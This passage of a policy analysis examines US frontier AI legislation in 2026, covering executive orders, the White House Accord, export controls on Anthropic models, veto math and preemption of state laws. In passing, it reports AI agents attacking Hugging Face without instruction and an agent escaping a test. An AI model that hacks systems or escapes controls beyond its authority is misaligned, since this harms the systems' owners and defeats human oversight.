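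Cruz went further in 2025 and tried to loosen existing rules. His SANDBOX Act (U.S. Senate's *S. 2750*, 2025) would set up a federal "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. According to Cruz, AI developers and users could ask for a two-year waiver or modification of a regulation that hindered them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*). Applicants would have to describe the safety and financial risks and how they would reduce them (Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies*, 2025). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the agencies' decisions. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, which could help it decide which rules to change (Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*).

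Cruz insisted that a sandbox "is not a free pass", but an advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* pointed to provisions that make it look like one. If an agency did not respond within 90 days, the company would get its waiver automatically, so an understaffed agency could have its own safety rule waived because it missed a deadline. Extensions could continue for up to ten years, and the White House office could overrule an agency that refused.

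The R Street Institute expects waivers to help with new uses of AI in health care, transport and finance, where old rules may block something useful. This is plausible but has little to do with frontier safety, because Congress has passed no frontier safety rules for an agency to waive. Waivers and frontier rules can also coexist. Obernolte said in 2025 that he was working on a House version of the SANDBOX Act, and the next year introduced the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both, it would need to say whether a developer could get a waiver from the Commerce Department's new frontier rules.

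By September 2026 Cruz had moved some way towards binding duties. In January Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, described him as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. In April he and Schatz introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to offer family accounts that let parents read their children's chats and set time limits. In September he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar over catastrophic risks, and he told Everett and Gold he was "frustrated" at the lack of an agreement. Even when he blocked Warner's bill, he said he shared the concern about safety. But he still stressed competition with China and the need to deal with state laws, and without a published text it is hard to know how demanding a duty he would accept.

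### Who opposes what

Neither chamber appears to have held a recorded vote on safety duties for frontier developers, so the best available evidence of members' positions is their statements, their bills and Cruz's objection on the Senate floor.

Johnson opposes new binding duties, at least for now. AP describes him as largely deferring to the White House, and Trump says existing powers are enough. Johnson wanted a national framework in March, so he might support a law if Trump did. Sen. Thom Tillis is a little more open to rules and suggested adding some form of certification to the industry's own rules, possibly like international quality management standards, Roll Call reported.

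Thune and Cruz accept the case for narrow duties. Either could vote against the FRONTIER Act as too broad and still support a law on biological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks complicate this position because they are the danger with the best evidence from 2026. A bill that left out cyberattacks would be easier to agree on but would not address the incidents that made many members want a law.

Other members want more than the main bills offer. Hawley called on 29 September for compulsory testing before release, and two weeks earlier he and Sen. Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Semafor reported in June that Hawley was reluctant to give AI companies anything like a victory, so he might reject a mild bill that they supported. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Sen.-elect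 Abdul El-Sayed want to ban superintelligence. Their proposals don't show that they would vote against a weaker bill, and legislators often settle for part of what they want.

Semafor found that many Democrats had a tactical reason to hold back in June, because they expected more influence over the law after the election. They now have that influence, but even a united majority will be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster. Thune, Cruz and Hawley could supply three of those votes. The sponsors would have to find another Republican for the fourth, because Tillis is retiring. If narrowing the bill to please Cruz lost them Sanders and El-Sayed, they would need six Republicans instead of four.

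## Executive orders and voluntary accords compared with statutes

Sponsors who found those votes would still need a president willing to sign their bill, and Trump says the government already has the powers it needs. His administration has dealt with frontier AI through executive orders, an export control letter and an accord with the companies. It can act much faster this way than Congress, but most of what it has done depends on the companies' consent or on who is president.

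### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but it can't impose a duty on a private company unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike.

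A president still has a good deal of influence over AI developers. He can direct agencies, as Trump did in June 2026 when he ordered federal cybersecurity officials to issue binding directives on defending government computers. He can also use powers Congress has already granted. Chip export licensing, for example, relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*.

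The government is a large customer, so a president can set terms for its suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Trump, in a June memorandum on military AI, barred vendors from disabling or modifying systems without prior approval if American forces depend on them. A company that doesn't sell to the military can ignore this. A president can also ask companies for voluntary agreements, like those CAISI has with several developers.

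President Trump needs Congress for most of what the sponsors of frontier bills want. Unless an existing statute provides for it, only Congress can create a general duty for every frontier developer and set fines for breaking it. Agencies cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but he cannot void those laws by order. Congress could pass a statute that expressly displaces them.

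### The Biden order of 2023

President Joe Biden relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that October. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The Act already made it an offence to wilfully ignore such a demand, so the duty was binding even though Congress had never voted on it.

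Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed regulation for the reports in September 2024 but had not finished it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the speed of the change as an achievement, saying that Trump acted "immediately" to eliminate "overreaching and harmful" policies.

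Trump did not need a vote in Congress to cancel Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI companies. He left the Act itself alone, so a later president could order the reports again as long as Congress kept renewing the Act. The companies could then face a reporting duty that came and went whenever the presidency changed parties.

A statute is harder to undo. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would have to pass a new law to repeal it, usually with 60 votes in the Senate. But a president who disliked the Act could weaken it without repeal. The president's Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could write lenient minimum requirements, and the Justice Department could decline to seek fines. The bill offers some protection, because state attorneys general who opted in could seek the fines themselves.

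### Early access under the June 2026 order

Trump planned to sign his own order on frontier models in May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Earlier versions asked developers for 90 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), while the version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

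Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agency measures hacking ability with classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

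A developer can decline at any stage. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might stay out, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that reviewers might need more time to find the risks. The definition of a covered model also leaves out dangers unrelated to hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

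The order provides no new money, but it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press names Sam Altman as the signatory for OpenAI, while El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* names Greg Brockman, the company's president.

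Each company promised four layers of control. First, it will monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This includes ensuring that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That provision is a clear response to the summer's incidents. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

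The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. If a company hired a lenient auditor, no regulator could fine it under the Accord. The signatories accepted that there might later be good reason to make the four layers compulsory, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal.

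The companies that signed the AI accord began to set deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committees by the end of January.

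OpenAI had already announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, as part of what it said were its commitments under the Accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a lot of access for a company to give when no law requires it. In September, however, Altman had pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. The agreements do not meet that pledge, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he hoped OpenAI would treat them as a first step. Under a statute, a regulator or court could decide whether the access was sufficient, whereas OpenAI can currently decide this itself by citing whichever promise is weaker.

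### Whether existing law is enough

On 14 September Trump said that the government already had sufficient criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, MeriTalk reported. Several existing powers do apply to them:

| Existing power | What officials can do | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | Prosecute people who use AI to steal money or identities, or who deceive others for gain | Release a model without testing it |
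| Computer crime law | Prosecute people who deliberately break into computers, with or without AI | Keep quiet about an agent that escaped from a test |
| Consumer protection law | Act against companies that mislead or unfairly harm customers | Avoid making any safety promises |
| Export control law | Require a licence before foreigners get certain technology | Operate without a safety plan or an audit |
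| Defense Production Act | Demand information for national defence | Release a model after reporting that it is dangerous |

In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize AI-related cases under the main federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, according to *New AI executive order addresses frontier models and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. These laws work well against a criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a bank. They are poorly suited to the July attack on Hugging Face, because the main computer crime statute generally punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. A prosecution would also come only after the damage had been done.

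Consumer protection law could make the Accord slightly more than a moral commitment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a company telling customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. But a cautious company could reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises, which would leave the public knowing less about its safeguards.

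The best evidence for Trump's claim is that the administration took two frontier models off the market in June through export controls, without a new law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Officials were concerned about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on 12 June, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

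It may not have had the legal power to do so. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the department cited an export regulation and a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export law controls the release of technology to foreigners. A person who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, but the model stays on the developer's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the answers could count as controlled technology, but objects that the department's letter targeted the models and that the department has said potential access alone is not a release.

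Even if the letter was lawful, the power behind it depends on foreigners having access to the model. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality might keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Anthropic didn't try to separate its customers by nationality. The letter also imposed no duties on any other developer, including one whose model had the same weakness.

The Defense Production Act better supports Trump's argument, because Biden had used it to make developers report their test results. Existing authority can therefore do more than some supporters of new laws suggest. But Trump revoked the order that used it, and those supporters want more than a duty to report. No federal statute clearly requires every frontier developer to follow a safety plan or submit to an annual audit.

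The administration is still studying the question. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on the federal government's role, including whether agencies could use their existing authorities to respond better to incidents. Clayton has said it will also consider what Congress could do, El Cronista reports. Its findings, due around the start of February, could weaken Trump's claim or give Republicans a reason to repeat it.

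### What the executive branch does better

The Commerce Department imposed export controls shortly after Anthropic released the models, and soon lifted them. Access began to return on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress had banned the models by name, Anthropic might have had to wait for Congress to pass another law.

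New statutes also usually take time to come into force. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most of it would not apply for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

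Officials can also adjust an order as models change. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Under the June order, the National Security Agency could presumably lower its threshold for hacking ability if a small model proved dangerous. The agency can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what hostile states can do, without revealing to them what its testers look for. Gottheimer and Lawler propose giving the agency a similar role by statute, but the president did not have to wait for their bill.

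The same speed allowed little outside scrutiny of the letter to Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. A bipartisan group of House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June for his legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026).

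A statute can allow fast action and still require fair procedure. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require hearings and written findings for its emergency orders.

Unwritten powers can also make it hard to tell what is voluntary. In June, OpenAI released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials which partners were taking part. It called this a "short-term step", Mayer Brown reports. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk, but it also had good reason to cooperate with an administration that could restrict a company's models by letter.

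### How members of Congress draw the contrast

Democrats who want a statute often emphasise binding requirements. Sen. Elizabeth Warren said in December that "Congress has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation", according to the Associated Press. Sen. Amy Klobuchar said her negotiations with Republicans covered "requiring developers to work with government experts", according to Reuters. Trump's June order sets up similar work with experts but does not require developers to take part.

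Republican supporters are more inclined to describe a law as a way to bring order to existing arrangements. Hawley's wish for "a little more process" around the administration's informal testing is typical. When Rep. Jay Obernolte published the June draft, two days after Trump's order, he said Congress "must take a thoughtful and bipartisan approach to regulating this critical technology", FedScoop reported. He and two other Republicans signed Beyer's letter of 15 September, a day after Trump said existing powers were enough. The letter ended with a warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot", according to MeriTalk.

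The MONITOR Act, a bill from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They may overstate the similarity, since the June order disclaims licensing and the controls on Anthropic were temporary. But if officials are already influencing releases through requests and letters, a developer might prefer published criteria and a right of appeal.

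Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times the office's recent allocation. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money through its annual spending bills. The larger sum could pay for more testers and computing power, and the office could plan beyond the next presidential order.

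A statute backing CAISI would make it much harder for a president to close, but a president could still give its most important work to another agency. Trump's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models to cover and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the tests. Congress could prevent this by assigning specific tests to CAISI in the statute, but developers could still refuse them unless Congress also made testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the results.

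### What a veto threat changes

Trump's remarks on 14 September suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Reuters concluded that the Senate proposal faced "long odds of becoming law" even if Congress passed it.

If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, sponsors in the next Congress would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, but only four Republican senators to end a filibuster. A bill written to win over Thune, Cruz, Hawley and one other Republican senator could therefore pass the Senate and still be blocked by a veto.

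A bill that passes late in the lame duck session can also be pocket vetoed. If Congress adjourns for good before the president's ten days to sign it are up, he can kill the bill by leaving it unsigned. Members cannot override a pocket veto and must start again in January.

A veto threat can also stop a bill before any vote, since leaders may not want to spend floor time on a bill the president will reject. Sponsors sometimes attach a disputed measure to a bill that members badly want to pass. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members had many reasons to protect that bill and would have fewer to protect a stand-alone AI bill.

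Democrats could instead bargain with Trump. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that they might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. It called on Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. Democrats could offer Trump some of these measures in return for frontier safety duties, though Daniels doubted that they could easily do this and still satisfy their voters.

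They could also start with the Accord. A bill that required only its four layers of control would be awkward for the signatory companies to oppose, and perhaps for Trump to veto. But it would leave out incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous model, so many Democrats would probably want more.

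## Whether federal rules should replace state AI laws

Sponsors of a federal frontier law have to decide what happens to the state laws that already cover the same companies. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three laws require large developers to publish safety plans, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits.

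Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which kinds of state law it displaces. If it doesn't, courts usually let a state law stand unless a company cannot obey both laws or the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one.

### Four forms of preemption

A moratorium with no federal rule would bar states from regulating AI without replacing their laws. Congress has treated taxes on internet access this way. Most states have been unable to impose them since 1998, and there is no federal tax.

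A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. For example, a state cannot make food companies print a different nutrition table from the federal one.

A federal floor is a minimum that leaves states free to be stricter. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more.

Congress can also limit a ceiling to certain subjects or a fixed number of years. States then keep their powers over other subjects, or regain them when the ceiling expires.

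Members who want the same safety duties can disagree about preemption because some see a federal law as a replacement for state laws and others see it as an addition. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would back an AI bill with preemption before Rep. Lori Trahan agreed. Obernolte accepted substantial federal duties in return. Rep. Ted Lieu wants a kill switch for dangerous models, but he and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix, 2026). Preemption, the draft's most disputed provision, was probably their main objection.

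### The 2025 votes and the December order

In 2025, Sen. Ted Cruz led an attempt to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Republicans put the moratorium in a large tax and spending package. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Sen. Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Blackburn was leading a bill that would preempt state laws while protecting children, intellectual property and conservative speech. The vote more likely shows that senators disliked a moratorium without federal protections.

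Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 with the annual defence bill, but could not get preemption into the final text. In December, President Trump signed an executive order. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, Lennett reports. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department was also to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws.

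In Utah, pressure from the administration seems to have stopped a state bill without a lawsuit. State Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, proposed making technology companies more open about how they protect consumers. He told NPR that the administration had sent a one-line memo calling his bill "unfixable", and that the bill never got a vote (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). A White House official said the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not specifically address the memo.

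Lennett reports that the administration's March 2026 legislative framework included a request for Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

### What the current proposals would displace

The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including laws that didn't concern frontier models or catastrophic risks. States would have kept laws on how people use AI, general laws such as those against fraud, and common law claims such as negligence.

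According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The office described the three frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but the draft doesn't make that distinction. States could not have enforced their own versions of those laws, though their attorneys general would have had a role in enforcing the federal one. After the three years, state laws still on the books could have come back into force.

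Obernolte and Trahan wrote a different clause for the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification related to those risks
- developers' reports of incidents to government

The bill sets no date for states to regain these powers. States could still pass general laws, protect minors, regulate those who use or deploy AI, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause matches preemption to the functions the Act takes over, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

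The FRONTIER Act would block some state requirements without replacing them. States could no longer require developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and the Act does not require such a report itself. Some companies would also no longer have to publish a safety plan. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years. California requires this developer to publish a plan. Under the Act, California could no longer do so, and federal law would not require a plan either, because the developer falls short of the Act's $1 billion spending test.

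In other ways the clause displaces less state law than it may seem to. California's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, because they govern how a company treats its staff. A state might even be able to ban the release of any model that can attack power grids, as long as it did not require disclosures or outside approval, though the developer could argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme.

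The meaning of "new" might also be disputed. The sponsors evidently mean to displace existing laws, and the clause forbids states to "enforce" as well as adopt them. But a state could argue that obligations it created before the Act are not new. Judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so Congress would do well to define the term.

Before their talks stalled, the Senate negotiators were considering preempting state laws by type of risk. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, their measure would have stopped states from enforcing laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If the measure covered only those two risks, a state could keep its rules on cyberattacks. The aides who described the plan said all of it was still being negotiated.

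Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November revision would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. This is close to a federal floor, because companies would have to obey the federal rule anyway, and displacing a weaker state law would mainly save them some duplicate paperwork.

It can be hard to say which of two laws is stricter. Suppose a state law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and counts failed safeguards as incidents, while the federal law gives them 72 hours but covers fewer kinds of incidents and leaves out failed safeguards. The state law is stricter about what developers must report but more lenient about the deadline. Congress could tell courts to compare each duty separately, which would let the state keep its rule on failed safeguards. If courts had to compare the laws as a whole, companies and states could argue for years about which was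 stricter.

### An Illinois audit under each form

Under the Illinois law, Bullock reports, outside auditors must follow accepted standards and best practices and have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Each form of preemption would treat the audit duty differently:

| Form or proposal | Could Illinois enforce the audit duty? | What audits would federal law require? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | No | None |
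| Full federal ceiling | No, if it went beyond the federal standard | Whatever Congress chose |
| Federal floor | Yes | Whatever Congress chose |
| June 2026 draft | Probably not for three years, at least for work before release | Audits every six months by a licensed body |
| FRONTIER Act | No, assuming "new" covers existing laws | Annual audits for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest |
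| Senate talks | Not for the risks that Congress named | Unsettled |
| Trahan's revision | Yes, unless it was less strict than the federal duty | Audits, including of recursive self-improvement |

The FRONTIER Act would change little for large developers, because its sponsors appear to have borrowed from Illinois. As in Illinois, auditors must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and follow generally accepted approaches and best practices. But Illinois could no longer change the audit duty, so its legislators could not tighten the rules if they found that auditors were too lenient with their clients.

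The June draft could have split the Illinois audit in two. It would probably have displaced the duty to audit how a developer tested a model before release, but it exempted "post-deployment activities", so Illinois might still have been able to require an audit of how the developer handled problems afterwards. The Senate plan could split the audit by subject. Illinois might be barred from requiring a check on biological risks but still be able to require one on hacking.

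Under Trahan's revision, a developer could probably satisfy two similar duties with one audit.

### Where development ends and use begins

The June draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it. This includes choosing what to train it for, fine-tuning it (training it further, often for a particular purpose), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned where development ends and deployment begins.

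The SAFECHAT Act, a Pennsylvania chatbot measure sponsored by Republican state Sen. Tracy Pennycuick, could fall on either side of that line. It requires AI companies to include safeguards against content that encourages self-harm or violence. The harm occurs when someone uses the chatbot, which suggests that the state is regulating use. But a company might build the safeguards by fine-tuning the model before release, which is development under the draft, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter that blocks harmful answers.

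DLA Piper expects state laws on chatbot conversations to survive preemption. This seems the better reading, since Pennsylvania's law is about what users see, not how the company controls it, and it would make little sense for the law to bind the company with the filter but not the one that fine-tuned its model. But Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no close precedent to follow.

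Companies also keep training their models after release. A developer that updates its chatbot every month is running a product while developing the next version, so a state rule about updates could be a rule about either the product or its development.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty by listing the subjects it preempts instead of relying on a definition of development. It would not preempt Pennsylvania's safeguards, because they are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. But its clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which need not be catastrophic. If a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot encouraged a user to attempt suicide, the exception for minors would protect the requirement for users under 18, but the Act might block it for adults.

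The state could reply that it was regulating the company as a deployer, since the company both builds the model and runs the chatbot. That argument might fail, because the bill treats a company as a developer unless it is "solely" a deployer. A court might still limit the clause to frontier risks, because its heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting". Congress could make that limit explicit by adding "catastrophic" to the clause.

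### The case for one national rule

Members of both parties argue that companies need uniform rules. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said only Congress could give innovators certainty, NPR reported.

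The argument for replacing state laws is somewhat persuasive because a developer usually builds one model for the whole country. If ten states each required a different safety test, the developer would have to pass all ten or stop offering the model in some states. Retraining a model for each state would be very expensive.

So far, though, the state rules for frontier developers differ little. Bullock describes the three states' transparency rules as substantially identical, and a company can publish the same safety plan everywhere. State laws vary much more on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those subjects to the states, so it would do little for companies that object to differing chatbot laws.

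The patchwork of state laws may well grow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, who think states may move faster than Congress. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). This gives supporters of uniform rules a reason to settle for a modest federal law now.

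Supporters also appeal to interstate commerce. In their article defending the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", DLA Piper reports. If a developer changes its model to satisfy California, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden it, but not readily. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the farms were in other states. Companies that want relief from state AI laws therefore have good reason to ask Congress.

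Obernolte and Trahan added that protections should not "depend on your zip code". This is a good argument for a federal law, but a federal minimum that states could exceed would also protect people in every state.

National security is a stronger argument for federal rules. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to manage the most serious risks. Illinois gave its officials no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and he expects auditors paid by developers to compete to cause them the least trouble. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal safety plan. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both plans and auditors.

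Even so, Bullock opposed the June draft as written because it overrode too many state laws. The federal government can test models for dangerous abilities while states require audits, and in most cases the two would not conflict. They would if a state required a company to publish test results that federal officials wanted to keep secret, but Congress could resolve that conflict by overriding only the state's publication rule.

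### The case for keeping state laws

Defenders of state AI laws often say the laws are needed because Congress is slow. Pennycuick told NPR that action in Washington "just takes too long". Fiefia said Congress was in gridlock and "can't act". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state legislators a "backstop for tech accountability", Roll Call reported.

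The record supports them. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53. California enacted that law less than three months after the Senate struck the moratorium. If the moratorium had become law, Obernolte and Trahan would have had no working state law to copy.

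Some of these defenders would still accept a good federal law. Texas state Sen. Angela Paxton, a Republican, dislikes a patchwork of state laws and would welcome strong federal legislation. Until it exists, she told NPR, Congress should "preserve the ability of states to pass laws". A member of Congress who agrees with her could still vote for a federal ceiling if it came with strong enough duties. But Rep. Chip Roy, also a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

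Critics also fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", Roll Call reported. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states" that protect workers, according to MeriTalk.

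Steinhauser's standard is useful, and the June draft fails it. The draft would have displaced California's compulsory summaries of training data, and according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it offered a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models and their data. The FRONTIER Act does better, at least for the largest developers, which would face both licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Neither California nor Illinois has both. The Act would also leave California's training data law in place, except where a disclosure concerned catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the progress but described preemption as still controversial.

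Even well-written federal duties may do little if officials do not enforce them. Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make frontier safety a priority. If his department set lax minimum requirements for safety plans under the FRONTIER Act, states could not add stricter ones. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would protect the public against lax federal requirements, but it would not provide the uniformity that Obernolte and the industry want.

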